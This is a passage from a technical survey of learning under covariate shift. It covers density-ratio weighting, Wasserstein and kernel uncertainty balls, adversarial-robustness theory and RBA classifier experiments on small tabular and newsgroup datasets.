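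A worse problem appears when some boundary completely separates the two samples. Logistic regression can then always lower its training loss by making its coefficients larger, so D(x) goes to 0 on every source point and to 1 on every target point. All the training weights therefore go to zero. For the RBA classifier, 1/w(x) goes to zero at the target points, and the predictions there become uniform.

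A classifier can separate the two samples perfectly even when there is no shift. A linear classifier with 1,000 coordinates can separate any 1,001 points in general position, however we assign them to the two samples, and a flexible neural network can do the same with far more points. Held-out data will expose that kind of memorisation, and regularisation limits it. When the distributions really are far apart, held-out accuracy is high too, but the classifier's probabilities may not be precise enough to estimate the ratio. Raising D(x) from 0.999999 to 0.999999999 at a target point multiplies the estimated ratio by 1,000 but improves the log loss there by only a millionth, so training does almost nothing to correct such errors.

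In *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025) call the classifier estimate impractical in high dimensions when the densities have little overlap.

### Proposed escapes

The Gaussian example shows that estimating the ratio and controlling the variance of the weights are separate problems. The ratio depends on x only through the sum of the coordinates, so anyone who knows this can project all 1,000 coordinates onto one line and compare two bell curves whose centres are 6.3 standard deviations apart. This makes estimation one-dimensional but does not change the weights, so their variance is just as high and 10,000 examples are still practically useless. The table applies the same distinction to the main proposals.

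| Proposal | Structure it assumes | Effect on estimation | Effect on the variance of correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional projection | The ratio depends on a few linear combinations of the inputs | Much easier | None |
| Projection pursuit | The ratio is close to a product of a few one-dimensional functions | Easier | None |
| Sparse ratio | The log ratio is a sum of known features, most with coefficient zero | Easier | None, though a shift in few variables is often mild |
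| Telescoping | One can sample distributions in between, and a classifier can learn each step | Easier | None |
| Probability path | The path is smooth, and a network can learn how the density changes along it | Easier | None |
| Doubly robust correction | A pilot model predicts the labels well | Errors in the ratio matter less | Smaller if the pilot leaves little unexplained |
| Capped or flattened weights | The user will accept a somewhat different target | Little | Smaller, at the price of bias |
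| Weighting a summary of the inputs | The labels and the model depend only on that summary | Easier | Smaller if the discarded inputs carried the shift |

Projection methods look for a small set of directions that contains the whole difference between source and target. Wang, Huang and colleagues regard this as too restrictive for many problems, and multiply together functions of single projections instead:

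w(x) ≈ f₁(a₁·x) × f₂(a₂·x) × … × f_K(a_K·x)

Each step finds one direction a_k and one curve f_k while holding the earlier factors fixed. With enough factors, the product can approximate very general ratios, and the Gaussian example needs only one. But errors in early factors carry over into later ones, and a ratio that needs hundreds of factors will still be hard to learn.

Sparse methods write log w(x) as θ·h(x) plus a constant and penalise the absolute size of the coefficients θ, which sets most of them to zero. If h contains every product of two among 1,000 variables, there are 500,500 coefficients, so these methods depend heavily on the assumption that few of them matter. Nagumo and Fujisawa allow an unbounded ratio and many outliers, provided that the user chooses a weight function that shrinks fast enough far from the centre. One function they mention is exp(−(x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴)). For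 standard normal inputs with ten coordinates, its average value is below 0.01, and it shrinks by more than a third with each further coordinate. The user would have to rescale the function as d grows, or it would give almost no weight to ordinary data as well as outliers.

Telescoping, which Yu and colleagues credit to Rhodes and colleagues, splits a hard comparison into easy ones. It places intermediate distributions between source and target, trains a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the estimated ratios. In the Gaussian example at d = 1,000, ten equal steps leave neighbours only 0.63 standard deviations apart. The best classifier for each pair is then right 62% of the time, as in the ten-coordinate case, and saturation is no longer a concern. Mixing a source point with a target point in suitable proportions produces samples from the intermediate distributions, so their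 densities are not needed. But the errors add up on the log scale. If each of the ten log-ratio estimates is too high by 0.1, the final ratio is too high by a factor of 2.7.

Path methods take the number of steps to infinity. Let p_t be a family of densities that runs from the source at t = 0 to the target at t = 1. Then

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂/∂t) log p_t(x) dt

The integrand, called the time score, measures how fast the log density at x changes along the path. If the mean of every coordinate moves steadily from 0 to 0.2, the time score is 0.2·Σ(x_j − 0.2t), and integrating it recovers the formula for log w(x).

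For real data the time score has no formula, so Yu and colleagues condition on the data point at which a path ends. Given that point, the intermediate distribution is Gaussian and its time score has a formula. They train a network by least squares to predict these conditional scores, and since least squares learns averages, the network converges on the time score of the whole path. Training was several times faster than with the previous objective in high dimensions, and the estimates were at least as accurate. They also prove bounds on the error of the estimated ratio. The method does not require a low-dimensional ratio, so it is more general than projection or sparsity, but the network must learn a function of all the inputs and of t.

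Intermediate distributions can reduce variance in other applications. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends tempering, which approaches a distant target in stages. Someone running a simulation can draw fresh samples at each stage, but a learner with a fixed set of labelled examples cannot, because it has no labels for the intermediate inputs.

A learner that reweights its examples can correct for part of the shift instead of all of it. Raising each weight to the power ½ and rescaling gives the right weights for a target shifted by 0.1 instead of 0.2. At d = 100, this raises the effective sample size of 10,000 examples from 180 to about 3,700, but the model is then trained for only half the real shift.

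The doubly robust method tolerates an imperfect ratio. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* proves that the leading term in its error is the product of the ratio's error and the pilot label model's error. If both errors shrink as n^(−1/4), their product shrinks as n^(−1/2). The bound for plain weighting, by contrast, depends on the ratio's error alone. Other terms in the doubly robust bound grow with the largest estimated weight. The analysis assumes a cap on that weight, so the compounding in the Gaussian example remains a problem.

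In the last row of the table, ten of the 1,000 coordinates determine the labels and the model uses only those. Only the density ratio over those ten then matters, and 10,000 examples are again worth 6,700. D'Amour and colleagues discuss the corresponding idea in causal inference, the prognostic score, a summary of the variables that contains everything relevant to the outcome. Choosing the summary requires knowledge of the labels, and a choice that looks right on the source can be wrong on the target. Ratios learned jointly with a deep classifier depend on the same kind of assumption when they use the network's features instead of the pixels. An invertible transformation, by contrast, leaves every weight unchanged.

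### The case for not weighting

Under covariate shift, the best prediction at each input is the same in the source and target distributions. A model that can represent the rule that makes these predictions, and has enough data to learn it, therefore does not need density-ratio weights.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the true relation is linear in all 1,000 coordinates, the noise has variance 1, and we fit ordinary least squares to 10,000 source examples. The expected squared error beyond the noise is about 0.111 on the source and 0.116 on the target, so the shift that made the weights worthless raises this error by 4% for an unweighted model.

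The argument depends on the model being right. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the model is a straight line, with source inputs of mean 0 and variance 1 and target inputs of mean 2 and variance 1. The best line for the source is y = 1, which has a mean squared error of 34 on the target. The best line for the target is y = 4x − 3, which has an error of 2. More source data won't move the unweighted fit to the target's best line. Weighting the data would, but it would reduce the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 180. Adding an x² term to the model removes the error without any weights.

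*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* traces this division back to Shimodaira's work of 2000, in which weighting helped markedly when the model was misspecified. It also cites a 2023 result by Ma and colleagues on kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that penalises rough functions. If the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted version with a well-chosen penalty achieves the best possible worst-case rate. If only the ratio's second moment is finite, a version with truncated weights achieves the best possible rate. Flexibility therefore reduces the need for weights, but the ratio still affects how much data the method requires and how strong the penalty should be.

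Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights, in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units all grow in proportion. They proved that once such a model has more parameters than examples, adding more never increases its error on the shifted data and makes it more robust to the shift. They also found that, without an added penalty, source error and target error have an exact linear relation as the number of parameters varies. They assumed Gaussian inputs, a shift in the inputs' covariance and linear true labels, so the results do not cover a straight line fitted to a curve.

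A flexible model can also lack the evidence it needs. Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, considers linear models with infinitely many coordinates and source data that span only some directions. The best model does not change with the shift, but the source data cannot determine its coefficients in the missing directions, because any values there fit equally well. Where the source data provide no evidence, the RBA classifier assigns every class equal probability. An unweighted model extrapolates according to its form and training procedure, and it may be right.

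Source residuals can reveal some misspecification, such as the curve in the example above, but only where there are source data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that cannot be distinguished using the labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Reweighting greatly improves learning on one task in the pair and badly damages it on the other, so a practitioner cannot determine from those data whether to reweight.

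## What theory says about uncertainty balls and adversarial risk in many dimensions

Uncertainty balls need no density ratio, so they avoid the difficulties above, but someone has to choose a radius. One natural rule is to make the ball just large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. When the ball does contain it, the loss on the true distribution cannot exceed the worst-case loss over the ball. For Wasserstein balls, this rule works badly when the data have many coordinates.

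### Why a ball that contains the truth shrinks slowly

Suppose the inputs are uniform over a cube with d coordinates and sides of length 1, and distance is the largest change in any coordinate. The points within r of a training example fill a small cube of volume at most (2r)^d. With n examples, these small cubes hold at most a share n(2r)^d of the probability, and everything outside them must move more than r to reach an example. Adding this up over all r shows that the Wasserstein distance (with p = 1) between the data and the truth is at least

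½ · n^(−1/d) · d/(d + 1)

The table compares this bound with the distance from the truth to a single point at the centre of the cube.

| Coordinates d | One point at the centre | Any 10,000 points, at least | Any 1,000,000 points, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 3,072 | 0.4998 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

With 100 coordinates, a million examples represent the distribution only slightly better than one point does. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove limits of this kind with a covering argument adapted from Dudley (1968). The argument applies to any n points, even the best-placed ones. Dudley also showed that random samples achieve the rate n^(−1/d) when d is above 2, so halving the radius takes about 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024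 times at d = 10 and about 10^30 times at d = 100.

Fournier and Guillin gave high-probability bounds in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013). Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used such bounds to set the radius of the uncertainty ball in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), but they warned that the resulting radius is too conservative in practice and recommended bootstrapping or cross-validation instead.

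A robust model can be so conservative that it ignores its inputs. On the cube at d = 100, an adversary with a budget of 0.495 can move every input to the centre without changing the labels. The inputs then carry no information, so the best robust model makes the same prediction for everyone. With 10,000 examples, a ball needs a radius of at least 0.45 to contain the true distribution, which is nearly as large as that budget.

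Real data have more structure than points spread uniformly over a cube. Weed and Bach prove that the rate at which the empirical distribution converges to the true one depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, and that tightly clustered data converge quickly at first. If the data have diameter at most 1 and lie in m balls of radius Δ, the expected distance between the two distributions is at most 12·√(m/n) for sample sizes n up to m/(4Δ²). For ten clusters of radius 0.001, this bound holds for up to 2.5 million samples, and at one million it is about 0.04.

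Images are less favourable. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) cites estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 13 for MNIST's handwritten digits, 26 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet's larger photographs. These dimensions are far smaller than the number of pixels, but halving the radius would still take about 8,000 times as many images for MNIST and 67 million times as many for CIFAR-10.

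### Guarantees without coverage

The guarantee is only that each model's worst-case loss over the ball is at least its true loss. It holds if the ball contains the true distribution, but it can also hold if the ball doesn't, because two very different distributions can give a model the same average loss.

A divergence ball around a finite sample only reweights the observed points, as Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, so it never contains a continuous true distribution. But it can still bound the true average loss of one fixed model. The worst case over a chi-squared ball of radius ρ adds √ρ standard deviations to the average loss on the sample, and the sampling error of that average is about 1/√n standard deviations. A radius of ρ = 2.7/n is therefore enough for the bound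 to hold with roughly 95% confidence, whatever the dimension.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved a result of this kind for Wasserstein balls and general losses. Take one model whose loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), its true loss exceeds its training loss by at most

L · √(τt/n)

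Here τ measures how tightly the data concentrate, and 2 is a safe value if no two points are more than 1 apart. A Wasserstein ball of radius r adds rL to the training loss when the Lipschitz bound is exact, so r = √(τt/n) is large enough. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives a radius of 0.024 for any number of coordinates. (The adversary must be free to move points outside the cube, or the ball may add less than rL.)

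Training chooses among many models, so the bound must hold for all of them at once, which brings back a dependence on dimension, though a milder one. For a smooth family with k parameters and n examples, Gao's general radius is of order √(k/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters confined to a set of diameter 1, the radius is 0.45 for 10,000 examples, which is no smaller than the minimum needed for the ball to contain the true distribution in the 100-coordinate cube. With a million examples, Gao's radius falls to 0.054, while containing the true distribution still requires at least 0.43.

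For some families, the radius can depend less on dimension. Kuhn and colleagues report that a radius of order √(log d / n) can be enough for p = 1 and smooth parametric losses. For linear predictors under Euclidean distance, Gao's radius does not depend explicitly on d, but its constant includes the typical length of an input. If each of d coordinates has variance 1, that length is √d, so the radius grows as √(d/n) but stays the same fraction of the length as d increases.

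Gao assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will be used. For p = 1, the tails of that distribution must be about as light as a Gaussian's, and the slope of the loss must be bounded. For p = 2, the condition on the data is stronger, and the slope must change smoothly, which excludes ReLU networks. The true loss may also exceed the robust loss by a remainder of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors and sometimes a factor of the dimension.

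Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick's *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) removes that remainder for smooth losses on bounded data and allows the radius to stay fixed as data accumulate. If sampling error requires a minimum radius of r₀, training with radius r bounds the loss on every distribution within √(r(r − r₀)) of the source. With r = 0.1 and r₀ = 0.02, that distance is 0.089. The radius must stay well below a critical value, at which the adversary can move all the data to where some model's loss is greatest. Above that value, that model's robust loss no longer depends on the data.

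*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the exact guarantee to ReLU networks and general transport costs, but with a constant that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If losses reach 1 and transport costs never exceed 1, the theorem requires at least 36,864·I² examples, where I measures the size of the model class and I² grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The theorem therefore covers networks in principle, but usually not those with more parameters than training examples.

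### Sampling error is not shift

In all these results the minimum radius shrinks as data accumulate, because it only has to cover sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, say that DRO with a vanishing radius protects against overfitting but not against shifts of any real size.

The earlier photograph example shows the difference. With 10,000 photographs, a chi-squared radius of 2.7/n lets the share of night scenes grow from 10% to about 10.5%. With a million, the share can reach only 10.05%. Wasserstein balls behave similarly in the Gaussian example. Moving each of 1,000 means by 0.2 puts the target 6.3 units from the source regardless of the number of examples, while a radius of √(d/n) shrinks from 0.32 with 10,000 examples to 0.03 with a million.

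Li and colleagues bound the loss on one particular target at distance D from the source. Beyond the lowest loss possible there, the DRO model's loss is at most

L · (distance from the target to the ball) + (penalty for radius r) + (gap between the best losses on source and target) + (sampling error)

L is the steepest slope of any model in the class. The penalty is how much the ball of radius r can raise the loss of the model that is best on the source. It is at most S·r, where S is that model's slope. Suppose L = 10, S = 4 and D = 0.5. The first two terms add up to 5 at radius 0, 2 at radius 0.5 and 4 at radius 1. The best radius equals the size of the shift, which a learner cannot determine from the source data.

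If S equals L, increasing the radius does not improve the bound. In Li and colleagues' example of this case, the loss is |1 − xz|, every source value of z is 1, and the user chooses x between 0 and 1. ERM gives x = 1, and so does DRO at every radius below 1.

They compare DRO with robust satisficing, in which the user names an acceptable loss and the method minimises how much the loss can rise above it per unit of shift. If the user accepts a loss of 0.2 in this example, robust satisficing picks x = 0.8. When z moves to 1.5, robust satisficing has a loss of 0.2 and ERM has a loss of 0.5. When z moves to 0.5, the losses are 0.6 and 0.5. In their analysis, DRO does better when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

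### Other distances

Changing the distance can also avoid the n^(−1/d) rate. The price is that the ball then controls fewer losses, or controls them less tightly.

Maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance, compares the average kernel features of two distributions. If kernel similarities lie between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.034 contains the true distribution with 95% probability given 10,000 examples, in any number of dimensions. But a bounded kernel does not measure how far away an outlier is. In the 1,000-coordinate Gaussian example with a kernel of width √d, source and target are 0.12 apart. A ball of that radius also contains every distribution in which 8.5% of the data have moved anywhere, so the worst case for an unbounded loss is infinite. The ball controls a loss well only if the kernel can represent that loss with a small norm, and in many dimensions an ordinary loss may need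 a very large one.

Entropy smoothing replaces the adversary's search for the worst point with a soft maximum over points sampled by adding Gaussian noise to each example. Azizian and colleagues prove a guarantee for this version at the n^(−1/2) rate with fewer conditions on the loss. However, their bound at the source distribution applies to inputs with the noise added. Noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each of 3,072 coordinates typically moves an input by 0.55, which may or may not affect the model.

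Fang and colleagues define the distance between distributions using the candidate models' losses. Their set contains the distributions that raise every model's expected loss by at most a chosen radius, subject to a limit on the second moment. The radius needed to cover sampling error is of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, even for some heavy-tailed, dependent or corrupted data. However, no model's worst-case loss can exceed its training loss by more than the radius, so the method guarantees a small rise in loss only under shifts that have a small effect on loss anyway. If every model's worst-case loss reached that limit, the method would rank the models exactly as ERM does.

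*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation* combines a limit on Wasserstein distance, which restricts how far an attacker can move the inputs, with a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which accounts for sampling error. According to the paper, too large a training budget can hurt performance on unperturbed data.

| Set of distributions | Radius needed for sampling error | What the user gives up |
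|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball that contains the truth | Order n^(−1/d) for d > 2 | A useful model, if d is large |
| Wasserstein ball that only bounds the losses | Order n^(−1/2), with a constant that depends on the model class | Coverage of the true distribution itself |
| Wasserstein distance between k-dimensional projections | Order n^(−1/k) for k > 2 | Control of models that use more than k directions |
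| Kernel ball | Order n^(−1/2) for a bounded kernel | Control of losses that the kernel represents poorly |
| Entropy-smoothed Wasserstein ball | Order n^(−1/2) | An exact bound for inputs without added noise |
| Set built from the losses | Order n^(−1/2), apart from logarithms | Shifts that raise any candidate's loss by more than the radius |

### How small perturbations add up

In adversarial risk, the radius represents an attacker's power, so there is no reason to shrink it as data accumulate. Dimension affects what the attacker can do with a given radius.

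For a linear classifier with weights w, the margin is y·(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to e lowers the margin most by moving each one against the sign of its weight. The margin then falls by e‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has Euclidean length 1 and d equal entries, each entry is 1/√d and the sum is √d, so the margin falls by e√d. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 coordinates, and a common limit in experiments is e = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. With these values the margin falls by about 1.74, compared with 0.03 for a classifier that uses a single coordinate.

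Whether a shift of 1.74 is large depends on the data. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, so does the score w·x, and the attack moves it by seven standard deviations. If all the pixels brighten and darken together, the score's standard deviation is 13.9 and the same attack hardly matters. More coordinates help the attacker most when each one carries weak, separate evidence, which is also when density ratios become extreme.

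### More examples and more parameters

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a problem in which robust learning needs many examples, although one is enough for ordinary learning. The two classes are Gaussian distributions in d dimensions with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4).

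The reason is clear when every entry of θ is +1 or −1 and the classifier's weights are the average of n labelled examples. Each weight is then the correct ±1 plus noise of size σ/√n. The noise largely cancels in the score, which averages d, so one training example is enough to classify new points well if σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4). The noise does not cancel in the sum of absolute weights, which is about 0.8·d·σ/√n when the noise dominates. An attacker can lower the score by e times that sum, so robust classification needs n above roughly 0.64·e²σ², where σ² grows as √d.

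With σ = d^(1/4)/3 and e = 0.5, the averaging classifier needs more than about 2 examples at d = 10,000 and more than about 210 at d = 100 million. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth in their Gaussian model, apart from a factor of log d. But in a second model, where each coordinate takes one of two values, rounding each input to the nearest allowed value before classifying it removes the need for extra examples. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the extra examples in the Gaussian model don't need to come with labels, because a learner can label additional inputs with its own first guess and train on those.

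*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2019) bounds the gap between training and test loss for linear classifiers. When the weights have Euclidean length at most 1, the attack adds a term of order e√d/√n to the bound. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photographs, this is 1.74/224, or about 0.008. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights instead removes the dependence on d. So for linear models, the attack can make a good margin harder to achieve, but it doesn't make the margin much harder to estimate.

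Bubeck and Sellke (2021) showed in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise allows must have a slope of at least order √(nd/p) somewhere, for d-dimensional inputs scaled to length about 1. About n parameters are enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 150 million, or 1.3 million if the right dimension is 26. The theorem requires noisy labels and inputs that concentrate as Gaussians do. It gives a minimum size for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee that a larger network will be smooth.

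### Concentration of measure

Other arguments apply to every classifier that makes any mistakes. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions and a classifier misclassifies 1% of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of a misclassified one, and 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on d, but the typical length of an input is √d. A distance of 2.33 is therefore 74% of the typical length at d = 10, 4% at d = 3,072 and 0.6% at d = 150,528.

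Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar result for data on two concentric spheres in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody did so for a broad class of distributions in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2019). Training can raise such a bound only by reducing the error rate, and the bound rises slowly. Cutting the error from 1% to one in ten billion increases the distance only from 2.33 to 6.4.

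The weak point of this theory is its assumption about the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator turns k Gaussian numbers into an image. Half of all images are then within 2.33 generator units of a mistake, while two random images are typically up to √(2k) units apart. The first distance is 3% of the second when k = 3,072 but 32% when k = 26, and a change that large would probably be visible. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated concentration from actual images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that it explained only part of the vulnerability of the robust classifiers then available.

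### Separated classes and low intrinsic dimension

If two classes are more than 2e apart, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearer class is perfectly accurate on both and withstands every perturbation up to size e. Yang and colleagues measured these gaps in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). In CIFAR-10, the closest training photographs from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one coordinate. For perturbations of 8/255, 2e is about 0.063, less than a third of that gap. They concluded that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle on such data.

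But a gap between samples is weak evidence of a gap between distributions. If someone generated 50,000 images of random noise and labelled them by tossing a coin, the closest pair would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart, even though there would be nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues also found gaps between test and training images, but random noise would show those gaps too. Stronger evidence that the classes are separate is that people still give a photograph the same label when its pixels change by 3%.

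Even real separation only shows that a robust classifier exists. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some well-separated data, a network's size must be exponential in d for it to be robust on new inputs, even when a linear rule classifies the unperturbed data perfectly. A network of moderate size can still be robust on its training examples. If the data lie on a surface of intrinsic dimension k, a size exponential in k is enough, and in the worst case necessary. At k = 26, that could be an enormous network. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that photographs are among the hard cases.

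Low intrinsic dimension also creates a difficulty, because an attacker can push an input off the surface, in directions in which the training data never vary. The data cannot determine the weights in those directions, as in Liang's linear models, and a large weight there lets a small push change the model's output a lot. Adversarial training penalises large weights in those directions, so it can fix this weakness without more data.

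### When the dependence on dimension was computational

In robust mean estimation, error can grow with dimension because of the algorithm. Suppose an adversary corrupts 10% of a sample from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and we estimate the mean by taking the median of each coordinate. The adversary can move each median by about 0.14, and with 10,000 coordinates these errors combine into a Euclidean error of about 14.

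Statisticians had long known an estimator, the Tukey median, whose error is of the order of the corrupted fraction in any dimension, given enough data, but nobody knew how to compute it efficiently in many dimensions. In 2016, two papers gave polynomial-time algorithms that came close to its accuracy. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, achieves an error that does not depend on the dimension d. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, by Lai, Rao and Vempala, achieves one that grows only as √(log d).

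The filtering method of Diakonikolas and colleagues works because bad points cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. If 10% of the points are bad, they must lie an average of 10 units away in some direction to move the mean by 1, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to at least 9.9. The algorithm finds the direction of greatest variance, removes points that lie too far out along it, and repeats until no direction has suspiciously large variance. A shift of 0.1 would leave the variance almost unchanged, so errors of about that size remain. The number of examples must still grow in proportion to the dimension d.

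No algorithm can avoid the n^(−1/d) rate, which holds for every set of n points, or the need for extra examples in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. In other robust classification problems, the obstacle may be computation. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) constructed a task in which a modest number of examples contains enough information for a robust classifier, but every algorithm in a broad class needs exponential time to find one.

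## Experiments on small tabular datasets

Most tests of the RBA classifier use small public datasets, and the experimenters created the shift by sampling unevenly. They therefore had target labels to score the predictions against, and sometimes a good idea of the true density ratio.

### Four datasets with a known bias

In 2014 Liu and Ziebart used four datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. The tasks were to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, acceptable cars from unacceptable ones, tic-tac-toe boards on which X has won from other boards, and nursery-school applications marked "not recommended" from the rest. The datasets have 6 to 22 discrete inputs and 958 to 12,960 examples.

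For each run they drew a random sampling rule, picked source examples in proportion to it, and took an unbiased sample as the target. The rule depended only on the inputs, so covariate shift held by construction. They estimated densities by combining this rule with sample statistics, and bounded the density ratio to limit the effect of estimation errors. They repeated this 50 times per dataset and compared RBA with logistic regression, with and without importance weights. All three methods used each input and its square as features. Log loss was in bits, so a uniform guess between two labels has a loss of 1.

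RBA did significantly better than 1 on all four datasets. Both forms of logistic regression did significantly worse than 1 on Mushroom, Car and Tic-tac-toe, but predicted well on Nursery.

A classifier can have a loss above 1 and still pick the right label more often than a coin would. One that is always 99.9% confident and is right 90% of the time has a log loss of 0.998 bits, about the same as a uniform guess between two labels. Logistic regression stays confident far from its training data, so a modest number of mistakes there is enough to make its loss high. On Car, importance weighting beat RBA in some of the 50 runs and had a much higher loss in many others.

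Liu and Ziebart explain the Nursery result by saying that the rival methods' way of extrapolating happened to suit that dataset. This may be because one of the eight inputs is a health rating, and an application is "not recommended" exactly when its health rating is "not recommended". A classifier that learns this rule from a biased sample will be right everywhere. In tic-tac-toe, a win depends on three squares together. Features that treat each square separately can only approximate this, and the best approximation probably changes with the sample.

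The results depend heavily on the penalty on the coefficients. A large enough penalty shrinks every coefficient to zero, which gives any of the three methods a loss of exactly 1. Liu and Ziebart tried a range of penalties and gave the two rivals heavy ones, because lighter penalties often led to extremely high losses. RBA needed only a mild penalty, matched to the sampling error in the source averages. Even heavier penalties would have removed the rivals' deficit, but a practitioner without target labels would not have known to use them.

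The unweighted logistic regression also tests Wasserstein DRO, because its norm penalty is equivalent to a Wasserstein ball with p = 1 and fixed labels. Distance here is measured on the inputs and their squares, as if they could take any value. A heavy penalty corresponds to a large radius, yet the method still did worse than a uniform guess on three datasets. The ball protects against small movements of the data, but the biased sampling had changed how common whole regions of the input space were. Enlarging the ball makes predictions less certain everywhere, whereas RBA's predictions become less certain only where source data are scarce.

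### Estimated ratios

In their 2017 paper, Liu and Ziebart estimated the ratio with a logistic regression that distinguished source inputs from target inputs, no longer using their knowledge of the sampling rule. They split each of four other UCI datasets on a feature, then sampled both parts unevenly along a principal component (a direction in which the data vary strongly). Each of the 30 runs used 100 source and 100 target examples.

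Another experiment used documents in six categories, machine-translated into several languages. A typical task was to train on the English and French versions and predict from the German and French ones. Each language had more than ten thousand features, compressed to 100, so a document in two languages had 200 inputs. The table gives average log loss in bits.

| Dataset | Inputs | Uniform guess | Logistic regression | Importance weighting | RBA | RBA with views |
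|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral | 6 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Seed | 7 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Vehicle | 18 | 2.00 | 2.82 | 2.59 | 1.82 | 1.68 |
| Spam | 57 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.97 | 1.80 | 0.85 |
| Documents, English to German | 200 | 2.58 | 11.04 | 10.39 | 2.44 | 1.88 |

The Spam result is the most damaging for RBA. Its loss was 1.80 bits, although in theory its expected loss is at most the entropy of its predictions, which cannot exceed 1 bit for two classes. The sampling depended only on the inputs, so a violation of the covariate shift assumption is probably not the cause. The remaining possible causes are errors in the estimated ratio and the feature averages, which came from only 100 examples.

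On the documents, RBA failed in the opposite direction and was barely better than a uniform guess. Liu and Ziebart attribute this to using a single ratio for all the inputs. English text is easy to tell from German, so that ratio is extreme and lowers confidence in the French inputs too. Giving the French inputs, which source and target share, their own ratio recovered much of the lost information. The covariate shift assumption is also doubtful in this task, because there is little reason for the same compressed coordinate to indicate the same category in two languages.

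A version of RBA that minimises mistakes instead of log loss was the most accurate method, or statistically tied for most accurate, on all four UCI datasets. On Spam, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 72.4% for a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for a wide gap between the classes). Adding importance weights to the support vector machine left its average accuracy unchanged to three decimals on every dataset.

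### Newsgroup messages with 1,000 features

Segovia-Martín and colleagues tested double weighting in 21 scenarios, with 100 random partitions for each. Sixteen scenarios came from four UCI datasets with 3 to 20 inputs. In these, they sampled source and target data with different probabilities on either side of a median. The other five came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups, in which the training and test messages date from different times. For these, they kept the 1,000 features with the highest Pearson correlation and drew 1,000 source and 1,000 target messages for each run.

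Their method with 0–1 loss had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 of the 21 scenarios. RuLSIF was best or tied for best in the other four. Its weights are the target density divided by an equal mixture of the target and source densities, so no weight can exceed 2. Plain RBA did not come first in any scenario.

The margins on the UCI datasets are mostly small, and two of the datasets, Blood and Haberman, are poor tests. About 76% of the examples in each belong to one class, so always predicting that class would give an error rate of about 24% on the full data. No method had an error rate below 28% in any of the eight scenarios built from these two datasets, though the uneven sampling may have changed the class proportions somewhat.

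The newsgroup margins are much larger:

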